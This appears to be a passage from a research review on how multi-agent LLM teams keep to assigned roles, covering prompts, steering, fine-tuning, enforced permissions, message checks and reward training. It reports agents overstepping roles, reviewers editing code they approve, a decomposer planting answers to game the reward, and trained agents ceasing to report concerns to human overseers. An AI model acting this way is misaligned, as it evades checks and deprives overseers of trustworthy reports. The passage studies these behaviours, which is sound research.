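The second row shows that the original prompts could be improved. Adding a reminder and two examples reduced the number of affected tasks by 39%, with no change to the model. So when a role prompt fails, the cause may simply be a weak prompt that the designer could still improve.

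The result for judge and retry probably overstates how well it works, because GPT-4o both triggered the retries and scored the outcome. If GPT-4o misses a kind of overstep when checking a response, it will probably miss it when scoring too. Even so, the method left oversteps in 15.3% of tasks and made runs 35% slower. RoleFix, which combines a model's judgement with rule-based checks, added only 8.3% to the running time in its own tests.

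Steering also reduced overstepping the most when Yang and colleagues ran MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.3% of tasks to 7.8%. The order of the other remedies changed, with judge and retry lowering the rate to 15.3% and fine-tuning to 19.3%, so the ranking in the table may not hold for other teams.

The detector limits the damage that steering can do. When the researchers added the vector constantly at a fixed strength, ChatDev agents overstepped in only 5.9% of tasks, but the quality score fell from 0.838 to 0.821, and agents that were already keeping to their roles sometimes wrote meaningless text. Switching the steering on or off, depending on whether p was above 0.5, was less effective and left oversteps in 9.8% of tasks.

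Steering corrected oversteps best in the middle-to-late layers, around layers 16 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. It did little in the earliest and deepest layers, although the detector remained accurate in the deep ones. In one example, the detector's estimated probability of an overstep began to rise before the code reviewer had written any code. With steering, the reviewer only recommended what the programmer should add. This is encouraging, though it is a single case, because the detector had learned from finished outputs and had to work on an unfinished one.

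Preparing the steering took about a ninth as much computation as fine-tuning. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide. It makes oversteps rarer, but 93 of the 1,200 ChatDev tasks still contained at least one. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so it is unclear whether steering would add much to a model that already follows its role prompt well.

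### Fewer oversteps without a higher clarity score

Zhou and colleagues also used fine-tuning, and wanted to train on a measure of adherence that needs no judge. Their role clarity score compares what each agent writes with every role description in the team. The first step turns the messages and the descriptions into embeddings, and the second calculates the cosine similarity between each agent's messages and each description. A softmax function then converts each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1. Ideally, an agent's own role would have a share of 1 and every other role a share of 0. If M is the table of differences between the actual shares and this ideal, the score is

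C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For two agents that each give a share p to their own role, this simplifies to C = 1/(3 − 2p). The score is 1 if each agent's messages match only its own role, and 0.5 if they match both roles equally.

The researchers fine-tuned the chief executive and product officer agents on ChatDev conversations in which both kept to their roles and used the right format. In one version, the training also rewarded a higher share for the agent's own role. The table gives results on 500 test tasks, using the strict reading of the closing marker.

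| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: tasks with an overstep | Qwen2.5-7B: clarity score | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks with an overstep | Llama-3.1-8B: clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.533 | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Good conversations | 10.6% | 0.521 | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Good conversations and clarity reward | 8.4% | 0.908 | 0.2% | 0.853 |

Training on good conversations accounted for nearly all of the reduction in oversteps. It eliminated Llama's oversteps and more than three-quarters of Qwen's, but hardly changed the clarity scores. Adding the clarity reward raised those scores greatly but prevented only 11 more oversteps in 500 tasks for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama's oversteps went from zero to one when the reward was added.

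The score and the count measure different things. If the score covers only the two fine-tuned agents, its starting value of about 0.5 means their messages resembled both role descriptions about equally, even in a team that completed more than half its tasks without an overstep. A chief executive and a product officer discussing the same product will write about the same subjects. The score also averages over an agent's whole contribution, so one forbidden paragraph in a long conversation barely changes it, but that paragraph makes the whole task count as a failure.

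Another reason the high scores after training are weak evidence of better behaviour is that the model can raise its score partly by representing the same words differently. During training, the message embeddings come from the model as it changes, while the role description embeddings come from the original model and stay fixed. A fairer check would calculate the score with a separate embedding model not used in the training.

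Yang and colleagues used a simpler score under the same name, the cosine similarity between an agent's output and its own role prompt. It also conflicted with the count in one comparison. In the MetaGPT runs, the fine-tuned agents scored higher than the judge-and-retry agents (0.834 against 0.813) but overstepped in more tasks.

Which agent needed the training depended on the model. With the clarity reward, training only the product officer reduced Qwen's rate from 46.4% to 18.0%, while training only the chief executive reduced it to 40.6%. With Llama, training only the chief executive brought the rate below 1%, while training only the product officer left it at 15.6%. A fix aimed at the weakest role in one team may therefore not work if the model changes.

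### Does overstepping make the work worse?

In ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues found that tasks in which an agent overstepped had quality scores 20.75% lower than other tasks and took 86% longer. These are correlations, so overstepping may not have caused either difference. A difficult task could lead to both a worse program and more overstepping, and a longer run gives agents more opportunities to overstep.

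The remedies provide better evidence, since they reduced overstepping on the same tasks. Quality rose under all of them, but not in proportion to the drop in overstepping. Adding examples to the prompt and using judge and retry produced almost identical quality scores, although one left oversteps in 25.9% of tasks and the other in 15.3%. The remedies may also improve quality in ways other than reducing overstepping. For instance, a steering vector contains everything that a role prompt changes on average, including the style and subject of the agent's writing, so it strengthens the agent's duties as well as its prohibitions.

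In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a much larger reduction in overstepping brought a smaller benefit. Fine-tuning cut Qwen's overstepping rate on the software descriptions from 81.3% to 15.5%, but its quality score rose only from 0.677 to 0.691, and slightly fewer of the programs ran. Llama's overstepping fell from 62.3% to zero, and its quality score rose more, from 0.617 to 0.676.

Both groups calculated quality as the average of three measures: whether the code was free of placeholders, whether the program ran, and how closely the code's embedding matched the description's. None of these checks whether the program does what the user asked, so a reviewer's useful repair could leave the score unchanged, and a program with the wrong behaviour could score well.

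The drop in token use is easier to explain. An agent that leaves the programming to the programmer writes less, and its teammates have less to read. With Qwen2.5-7B, steering cut the average from 37,700 tokens per ChatDev task to 24,300.

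## Limits enforced outside the prompt

Better prompts, fine-tuning and steering make an agent less likely to overstep its role, but it still can. Designers can also put limits in the program that runs the agents, and these hold whether or not the model follows its instructions. The program can restrict which files and tools an agent can use, accept messages only in a fixed format, or check each message before the rest of the team sees it.

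| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File and tool permissions | Reading, changing or running anything outside the permitted set | Sending a teammate the text of a forbidden edit, or doing the permitted job badly |
| Fixed message format | Leaving out a required field or adding one that the role lacks | Putting wrong or forbidden content in a permitted field |
| Check on each message | Passing on a message that breaks a rule the check can detect | Violations that the check misses, and actions that do not pass through it |

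### Permissions and message formats

The simplest permission is a list of tools an agent may call. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that bundles tools and instructions into roles. A router blocks any call to a tool outside the roles the agent has loaded, so an agent with only a first-line support role cannot call an administrator's tools, even if a user presses it to. But the agent can load a second role when the conversation moves to another subject, so the strength of the limit depends on the rules about which roles it may load.

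A list of allowed tools is also a coarse limit, since an agent that may send email can still send the wrong file to the wrong person. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for agent teams, compares the details of each tool call with the object, content, operation and recipient that the agent's permission covers, and labels the call a match, a mismatch or uncertain. Fixed rules settle the simple cases, but a language model judges the rest, so finer permissions can bring back some of the reliance on a model that they were meant to remove.

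Permissions can also widen when one agent delegates to another. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that the program recalculate them at every handoff. The second agent could then take only actions that the first agent was allowed to take and that the original requester was entitled to authorise. The first agent could not grant more by claiming that its teammate has permission.

A fixed message format limits what an agent can pass on. In the mathematics experiments, the format kept the planner from stating an answer, though not from working one out. Formats can also protect a team's structure while its roles change. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a system that revises its own roles. Each role is a card with set fields for its prompt, capabilities, type and way of communicating. The program accepts a change only if the team still has every required capability, its messages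 still flow without loops, and the agent that assembles the final result stays in place. These rules cover the team's structure, so an agent can still ignore the prompt on its card.

### Prompted and enforced roles in TeamBench

TeamBench, published in May 2026, offers the most direct comparison of prompted and enforced roles. Its designers gave the three agents these permissions:

| | Planner | Executor | Reviewer |
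|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Read | None | Read |
| Short brief | Read | Read | None |
| Project files | None | Read and write | Read |
| Test logs | None | Read and write | Read |
| Commands | None | Run | None |
| Messages | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Sign-off file | None | None | Write |

Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the folders it may use. The executor cannot find the specification with any command because the file is not in its container. But all three agents can write messages, so a reviewer that cannot edit a file can still send the executor a corrected version to paste in.

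Kim and colleagues planned 450 runs to test the effect of enforcement, using 25 tasks, three model families, two random seeds and three versions of the team. In the prompt-only version, the agents had the same role prompts as in the enforced version but shared their tools and message history. The enforced version gave each agent its own tools and message history. A third version enforced the permissions but kept the shared history. After exclusions, 400 runs remained, 298 of them in the first two versions.

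| | Prompts only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Pass rate | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Average share of turns with a violation | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Reviewer attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Cases of the executor planning for itself | 261 | 416 |

The pass rates did not differ significantly. Under enforcement, reviewers tried to edit code far less often, and the remaining 72 attempts could not succeed, but executors did more of the planner's job. Enforcement therefore changed which oversteps occurred much more than how many. The two kinds totaled 517 without enforcement and 488 with it, and the share of turns with a violation was almost unchanged.

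The executor planned more in the enforced version because it no longer saw the planner's work in a shared history. It had only a short brief and whatever messages arrived, and had to fill in the gaps. Permissions cannot prevent this, because planning requires no tool. Planning by the executor is also a much less serious violation than a reviewer rewriting the code it is about to approve.

The permissions may not be the only reason editing attempts dropped. A reviewer with a separate history also reads less of the executor's coding, so it has fewer examples of coding to continue. The third version of the team could have separated the two effects, but it lost 48 of its 150 runs when a usage quota ran out. Its pass rate was 48.0% among valid runs and 32.7% with the missing runs counted as failures, so Kim and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive.

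### What a boundary is worth when the score stays the same

If a designer only wants more tasks solved, this comparison gives no reason to enforce roles and little reason to avoid enforcing them. However, the study was too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points. The 95% interval for the enforced team's pass rate ran from 32.4% to 48.6%.

Enforcing a limit can still be worthwhile because the pass rate measures only the finished work. Without enforcement, reviewers tried to edit the code an average of 1.7 times per run. A team could pass after such an edit, but the reviewer's approval would no longer mean that a second agent had checked the final version. With enforcement, the designer knows that only the executor changed the project.

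The benefit is clearer when a forbidden act does harm that the task's tests do not measure. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses teams of three to seven agents and lists the tools each role must not use and the teammates it must not contact. A care coordinator that opens private records, or an agent that places a trade without authority, commits a serious violation even if the team completes the task. If one run in 200 ended in an unauthorised trade, the average success rate would barely change, but the designer would still want to block the trade. The benchmark therefore scores these violations separately from task completion.

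### Team value and the strength of a single agent

TeamBench's teams and single agents differ little on average, but the gap varies widely between tasks. Kim and colleagues sorted 155 tasks into five equal groups by the score of a single agent running on Gemini-3 Flash. The full team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the lowest-scoring group and 8.8 points higher in the next. In the other three groups, it scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower. The researchers suggest that planning helps when a single agent cannot get started, while the reviewer's interventions spoil work that was nearly finished.

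Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Scores vary from run to run, so the lowest group includes tasks on which the single agent was unlucky, and a second attempt at that group would tend to score higher. For the same reason, a second attempt at the highest group would tend to score lower. Sorting the tasks by one set of single-agent runs and comparing the team with another set would remove this bias.

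The same problem affects one of Kim and colleagues' checks. They expected teams to help most on tasks where the specification matters most, measured by how much better a single agent scores with it than without it. Instead, teams helped less on tasks where this gap was larger (a correlation of −0.45). But a higher score for the single agent with the specification both widens the gap and reduces the team's benefit, so chance variation in that score pushes the correlation below zero.

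A comparison across models, on 90 tasks, seems at first to support the pattern. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Model | Single agent, full access | Single agent, no specification | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 |

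The first three models did badly as single agents with full access and gained 15 to 20 points from the team. But with all three, a single agent without the specification did at least as well as the team. Something about the full-access version probably held these models back, perhaps trouble with the longer instructions. The evidence that teams help weak single agents is therefore much less secure than these gains suggest.

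### An agent's weight follows its tools

The experiments on removing whole agents suggested that a team may depend on an agent mainly for its tools. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much teams running on GPT-5.4 depended on each member. They ran each team with every possible subset of its agents and averaged the change in success from removing a given agent.

On competitive programming problems, the team had a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. Only the coder could write the solution, and only the tester could run it. Removing the coder lowered the success rate more than removing any other worker did, by an average of 0.62 when the agents worked separately and 0.64 when they exchanged messages as equals. This follows from the permissions, since a team without the coder cannot produce a program. In a Minecraft-style crafting task, most of the credit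 among the workers went to the two agents that could both move and smelt items.

In a third task, four agents searched a collection of documents to answer difficult questions. They had different personas, such as a candidate finder and a biographical checker, but identical tools. Lu and colleagues scored how evenly credit was spread among the agents from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every agent contributed equally. Teams of equals scored 0.986 on the search task and 0.148 on the programming task. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed as well as the tools. A firmer test would move the same tools between roles within one task.

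TeamBench contains a small experiment closer to that. In five tasks, the planner had an analysis tool, such as a scanner for security flaws. Over 200 runs with three Gemini models, the full team averaged 60.6%, and a version without the analysis averaged 44.9%.

An agent's decision rights can matter as well as its tools. In teams with an orchestrator, only that agent assigned the work, decided when to stop and wrote the final answer. It had no tools for acting on the task, yet removing it hurt performance the most on all four benchmarks. Replacing its model with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B changed the success rate by only −0.04 to +0.03, so the teams depended much more on having an orchestrator than on which model it used.

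### Tying rules to actions

Permissions are effective because they apply at the moment an agent acts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that every safety-critical rule should work this way. They contrast this with "constraint drift", in which a rule appears in the first prompt but loses force as agents summarise, delegate and call tools.

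Suppose a user asks a team to fix a login bug and forbids it to delete files outside the login module. One agent summarises the instruction as "clean up irrelevant files", and a second agent follows that summary and deletes a failing test outside the module. The team may then truthfully report that all the tests pass, so checking the final report would not reveal the violation.

Their remedy is to store each rule outside the conversation, with a version number, a scope and a test that a program can run. Before any critical action, the program predicts the action's effects and checks them against the current rules. For example, the agent that writes the fix can change files only in the login folder, and a command to delete a test is blocked regardless of what the agent has read. The program also records why it allowed or blocked each action. The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions: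 that every critical action passes through the check, and that the program predicts the action's effects correctly.

Li and colleagues illustrated the argument with 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled sensitive information. Filtering only the final output cut leaks in that output from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but sensitive content still passed between agents or into shared memory in 68.8% of runs. Checking each of those channels reduced that figure to 4.6%. The size of the drop is weak evidence of how a live team would behave, because the program edited old records and the agents had no chance to react. Live agents might fail without the information or pass it on in a form the filter misses.

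A check can also be too strict. In another test on these records, the strictest policy removed all forbidden content, but it also removed everything the final output was allowed to contain. A policy that distinguished between types of information kept all the allowed content, but forbidden content was exposed in 1.7% of runs.

The main objection is that many instructions, such as "be careful with this data", have no clear test. Li and colleagues accept this and would leave such instructions to written policy or human review. They want formal rules only to decide whether a critical action may go ahead. Prohibitions on deleting files or contacting outsiders are therefore good candidates for enforcement, but a duty such as "review the code thoroughly" is not.

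### Checking handoffs with fixed rules

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a commercial system that checks each handoff between agents against a written contract, without using a language model. The system checks content as well as form, so it blocks a pricing agent's complete, correctly calculated offer if the discount is 40% and the contract allows only 10%. In one simulated insurance claim, it stopped a payment of €1,310 because the contract allowed only €810.

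The evaluation covered 522 runs of six simulated workflows, such as hospital triage and online retail, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. The system halted 94 runs, and Elina reviewed every halt by hand. She found that 58 halts stopped a real defect, one was a justified request for help, and 35 were false alarms on correct work. Eight of the false alarms occurred because the system treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing information. Another 22 occurred because the system carried over its record of failures from earlier runs and became too strict.

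When the false alarms were counted as failed work, the checked teams scored lower than the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows. An earlier version of the paper reported gains in all six because its scoring programs gave credit for many of the false alarms. Elina has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs. A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, so a wrong rule keeps blocking correct work until someone finds it, but it is easier to find than a model's erratic judgement. The system also includes a check on role boundaries, which these experiments hardly tested.

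### ATC: rewriting messages that break a role

A program can also repair a faulty message instead of halting the run. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, November 2026) presents one such system, Agent Trajectory Control. Each role has a contract that lists what its messages may do, such as ask, verify or delegate, and which behaviours are required or prohibited. If an executor says it will mark a request as approved in the team's shared memory, ATC has the message rewritten to say that the executor must wait for the agents responsible for approval and memory.

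The program gives each proposed message a drift score with four parts:

E = α D_out + β D_leak + γ D_ling + δ D_logic

An embedding model turns the message into a vector z, which is used to calculate D_out and D_leak. Each role has its own region of the vector space, built from its description and from examples of good messages. D_out is the squared distance from z to the region for the agent's role, and D_leak measures how much of z lies in other roles' regions. D_ling adds up a classifier's confidence that the message does things the role may not do, such as delegating. D_logic counts prohibited behaviours that are present and required ones that are missing.

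In a pilot sample, messages that had drifted from their roles averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31 on the four parts of the score. With the chosen weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, their average score was 1.47, compared with 0.36 for messages that kept to their roles.

The program then looks for a target vector z′ in the agent's own region that minimises

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

The first term keeps the target close to the original message. In the second, Q picks out the part of the vector that lies in other roles' regions, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. A language model rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract. The program then scores the new version but, in the published algorithm, releases it whatever the score. ATC therefore makes violations rarer but, unlike a file permission, doesn't make them impossible.

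Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on simulated office work, general teamwork tasks and software repairs. The table shows results on the office tasks for teams of twelve agents from at least five model families. The fixed workflow, which prescribed the order of communication, performed best among the methods other than ATC. In the three stress tests on the right of the table, the researchers asked an agent to do another's job, sent a correct result through an agent with no authority to act on it, or revised an earlier decision.

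| Method | Tasks solved | Turns consistent with role | Drift score | Solved: another's job | Solved: wrong authority | Solved: revised decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 67.4% | 0.41 | 42.5% | 39.8% | 44.1% |
| Fixed workflow | 66.8% | 78.2% | 0.29 | 57.9% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| ATC | 76.4% | 93.5% | 0.11 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 72.1% |

ATC's scores fell by 4 to 8 points in the stress tests, compared with 15 to 19 points for role prompts alone. ATC solved 44.2% of the software repair problems, and the fixed workflow solved 36.4%. ATC's gains over the fixed workflow were smaller, at 5 to 7 points, in teams of ten agents that all used the same model.

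The drift score is weak evidence of success because ATC is built to reduce it, while the other methods had no access to it. Role consistency is a separate measure, but it comes from an automated judge. The strongest evidence is therefore the number of tasks solved, which depends on neither the drift score nor the judge.

Even that number may not reflect better role adherence, because ATC rewrites every message and the other methods do not. When ATC rewrote only messages with a drift score above 0.50, about a quarter of the total, the team solved 71.3% of the tasks. Rewriting the rest added another 5.1 points, although most of those messages had probably kept to their roles. A version of ATC without rewriting still solved 69.7%, about ten points more than role prompts alone, and the paper does not explain how detecting drift could help if the messages stayed the same. A useful control would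 be to have a model revise every message for general quality without mentioning roles.

The models may also have been weak. The paper does not name them, but a single agent solved only 27.9% of the software problems. The limit of 512 tokens per message may have contributed to the low score.

ATC increased the time per task from 24.3 to 32.4 seconds and the number of model calls from 12.4 to 15.2. An increase of only 2.8 calls is hard to reconcile with rewriting every message, which should take about one extra call per message. Rewriting can also remove useful content. In 100 messages where two roles legitimately overlapped, about 6% of the corrections did harm, rising to 18% when the researchers quadrupled the penalty for resembling other roles.

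Permissions have a different drawback. Agents must rely on messages for information they aren't allowed to read themselves, and some of it gets lost, as it did between TeamBench's planner and executor. An executor without permission to read the specification can't look up a requirement it missed.

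## Training that rewards only the final answer

Unlike permissions and message checks, training changes the model's weights, and therefore how an agent responds to its role prompt. Developers often train teams with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the team's final answer is correct, it is the same no matter which agent did the work.

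In July 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that rewarding only the final answer can cause role drift. In two small question-answering systems, accuracy rose while the agents departed from their roles.

### One reward for every agent

Suppose a team of two agents attempts a question four times and gets it right once. A simple training method, REINFORCE with a group baseline, scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the four attempts from its own. The correct attempt scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one scores −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt and lowers it for every token in the others. Both agents' tokens get the same score, so if one agent did all the work in the correct attempt, training reinforces the other's messages just as strongly, even though they contributed nothing.

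In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), one agent planned the reasoning and another carried it out. After joint training, the second agent often returned blank messages and left the work to the planner. Instructions against trivial replies only partly fixed this.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training a Chinese model as an orchestrator while keeping its subagents' weights fixed, because a correct final answer does not prove that every subagent worked well. The orchestrator could still learn to do everything itself, so the training included a bonus for creating subagents. A second bonus, for completed subtasks, was needed to stop it from creating subagents with nothing useful to do.

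### A decomposer that supplies the answers

The first system in the July 2026 study paired a decomposer running on Qwen2.5-7B with a much weaker solver, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The decomposer's prompt includes an example of how to split the question "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?" The first sub-question asks for the country. The second should be "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. The prompt gives "What is the population of Nepal?" as a bad version, because the decomposer would have answered the first sub-question itself.

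Training that rewards only the final answer favours a decomposer that oversteps its role by doing some of the solver's work. If the solver has to identify the country, it may fail, and then the second step fails too. If the decomposer takes "Nepal" from the supplied passages, the solver has one less step to get wrong. If the decomposer writes the final answer into the last sub-question, the solver only has to copy it.

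Over ten passes through the training questions, the share of sub-questions containing a planted answer rose from 14% to 60%. Most of the rise came in a single pass after the fourth, when the share tripled. Accuracy on 200 test questions rose from about 24% to 55%. When Cao and colleagues added a penalty to keep the decomposer in its role, accuracy reached only about 30%. Averaged over three runs, the penalty removed 86% of the accuracy gain.

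The researchers interpret the 86% as the part of the improvement that came from doing the solver's job. The figure varied widely between runs (±19 points), and the penalty may also have blocked legitimate learning, which this calculation would count as drift. To check, they compared the changes to the model's weights. Without the penalty, the changes pointed partly in the direction associated with drift (a projection of +0.50), and with it they did not (−0.06). But successive changes under the penalty also pointed in almost unrelated directions, which could mean either that little legitimate learning remained or that the penalty hindered learning in general. A more direct test would be to have a program replace each planted answer with its reference number before the solver reads it.

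### A reader that answers from memory

In the second system, one agent writes a search query, a fixed search program retrieves a passage from Wikipedia, and another agent, the reader, answers a yes-or-no question. Both agents run on Qwen2.5-3B. The reader has instructions to answer from the passage or to say that the passage does not support an answer.

The model may already have learned that Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are both in California. If so, it can answer "yes" to the earlier question of whether they are in the same state without reading the retrieved passage. Recall then earns the reward whatever the search finds, while reading earns it only if the search finds the right passage. Over many such questions, training shifts the reader towards recall. The altered passage that places Mount Diablo in Nevada reveals this shift, because a reader that relies on memory still answers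 "yes".

After initial fine-tuning, the reader followed altered passages 86% of the time. Reinforcement learning gradually reduced this to 54%, barely above the 51% expected from a reader that ignores the passage. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's main table gives 59% near the end of training, and a separate comparison gives a baseline of 75%.

The reader also did not come to rely entirely on memory. When the passage was unrelated to the question, it answered correctly 19% of the time, compared with 3% for a reader trained with the penalty. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the reader trained without the penalty probably still declined to answer most of these questions.

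### Role Anchor

The penalty, called Role Anchor, uses the log-ratio u, which measures how much the role prompt changes each token's probability compared with a neutral prompt. Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers save a frozen copy of the model. At each position in the text, they take the five tokens that the current model considers most likely, calculate u for each, and subtract the average:

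ū(v) = u(v) − (average of u over the five tokens)

They do the same with the frozen copy. The penalty L is the average squared difference between the two sets of ū, and training maximises

expected reward − λL

where L is summed over the agents and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Subtracting the average, or centring, lets the model improve at its task without incurring a penalty. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the role prompt triples the odds of A. If A has a probability of 0.10 under the neutral prompt, it has 0.25 under the role prompt. Training then raises the neutral probability to 0.50 and the role probability to 0.75. The role prompt still triples the odds, but u has fallen by 0.51 for both tokens. Without centring, the penalty would discourage this change. The centred values stay at +0.55 for A and −0.55 for B, so the penalty is zero.

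Role Anchor preserves the difference between the agent's behaviour under the two prompts, but that behaviour can still change under both. If B began a forbidden act, and training raised the odds of that act by the same factor under both prompts, the penalty would also be zero. In these experiments, the agents' measured behaviour did stay close to where it started, including its flaws. The decomposer still planted answers in 14% of its sub-questions.

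| | Reinforcement learning alone | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer system: sub-questions with a planted answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Reader system: accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader system: altered passages followed | 58.9% | 86.9% |

The loss of accuracy in the reader system may be avoidable. In a comparison of penalty strengths, the weakest penalty raised the share of altered passages followed from 75% to 90% and accuracy from 34% to 41%. However, accuracy without a penalty was 34% in that comparison and 45% in the main one, so differences of a few points are not reliable. Role Anchor made training about a fifth slower, and only developers who can train the model's weights can use it.

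### Is a team that scores higher simply better?

The roles a designer assigns are a guess about how to divide the work. If training leads to a different division that produces more correct answers, it seems hard to justify giving up 25 points of accuracy to keep the original one.

Some evidence suggests that roles based on agents' behaviour can beat handwritten ones. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped agents' past turns by what the agents did and what followed, then turned the groups into role instructions for a new team. On MuSiQue, the collection of multi-step questions also used to test the decomposer, this team gave exactly the right answer 31.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the best of the teams with no roles, handwritten roles or random roles. Some of that gain may come from ExRole's training method, which also rewards useful individual turns.

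Cao and colleagues reply that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't measure everything the designer wanted from the roles. Their best example is a document that changes. Designers give a reader a search tool partly because the model's memory goes out of date, so a reader that has drifted from its role scores well only until the facts change. The altered passages simulate such a change.

A separate experiment in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model on questions about scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but fell from 44.5% to 39.2% on copies edited to support a different answer. The harm was greatest on questions where the model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. This training did not use a final-answer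 reward, so the problem is not limited to training that does. When a document agrees with what a model already remembers, an ordinary training example does little to teach the model to rely on the document instead of its memory.

Accuracy and reliance on documents do not have to conflict, though. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the exact passage that settled each question, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones. Training on pairs of documents with different answers also recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited papers, but lowered accuracy on the originals by half a point.

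The argument about cheaper solvers is weaker, because the drifted team used the same small solver as before and got more answers right. Planted answers can also make parallel work easier, because a solver can look up the population of Nepal without waiting for another agent to identify the country. The more serious problem is that the team may no longer need a solver, since the 7B model could just give the answer if it has already worked it out. The paper doesn't report a score for that model alone, so it is unclear whether the drifted team did better than a single agent.

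Drift also makes a team harder to audit, because when the decomposer writes "Nepal", the record does not show how it arrived at that. This is a loss only if someone checks the records.

Drift therefore matters when the role serves a purpose that the reward does not measure. In that case, a designer can penalize drift from the role or make the reward measure that purpose, for instance by including altered documents in the training questions.

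Measuring each agent's contribution would not be enough. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent according to how the result would change without it, and *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) divides a research team's reward according to what each subagent's report contributed. These methods should discourage idle agents, but a decomposer that plants correct answers contributes a great deal, so it could earn even more credit. Blame is also hard to assign. In an example from *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), an inspector wrongly rejects a correct answer because the solver supported it poorly. Training only the inspector would not fix the solver's poor support, and training all the roles together worked better in the paper's experiments.

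### Other trained teams

The evidence from the decomposer and the reader covers only two systems, three runs per condition, and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also deliberately chose a very weak solver, which increased the incentive to bypass it. Results from other trained teams are more mixed.

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All the teams improved, and the agents adapted to their team's structure. For example, an agent that combined three answers learned to approximate a majority vote.

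On the mathematics problems, an evaluator that could send answers back for revision mostly learned the narrower job of returning those that the length limit had cut off. With the two larger models, a fixed rule that returned every cut-off answer did about as well. With the smallest model, the evaluator's comments often stated the answer, so it was doing the generator's work, much as the decomposer did the solver's. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once, so they could not measure how much these results vary between runs.

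A much larger experiment found that a shared reward can increase the division of labour. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play both a chief executive and the specialists it hires, up to eight of them. Every agent received the same team reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

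The executive chose these roles itself, so training could not weaken a division of labour set by a designer. The job titles also do not show whether the specialists kept to their jobs. The researchers penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the reward did not depend only on results.

Zarov and colleagues also found that agents became less likely to report problems to people, which the reward did not cover. In one simulation, the agents could take control from a human committee or report concerns to an independent inspector. They never took control. At step 50 of training, they reported a concern in all 30 runs, but from step 100 onwards they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In a simulated cyberattack, reporting fell from 77% of runs to none, although the agents still refused to take part. In a third scenario, about a falsified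 safety report, the share of agents that alerted the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then rose to 53% by the end of training.

The researchers suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they did not test this. Repeating the training with a reward for reporting would help test it, and training a single agent on the same tasks would help show whether the decline depends on having a team.

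## Echoing and conformity: taking over another agent's position

Training changes an agent before a run begins. During the run, other agents' messages can also pull it away from its role. Sometimes this leads to echoing, where the agent abandons its role and adopts the position or manner of the agent it is talking to.

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated hotel booking. A guest's agent bargained the hotel's agent down to $140 a night, accepted, and gave the name John Smith. The hotel's agent confirmed the reservation. The guest's agent then congratulated "Mr. Smith" on his booking and said the hotel looked forward to welcoming him.

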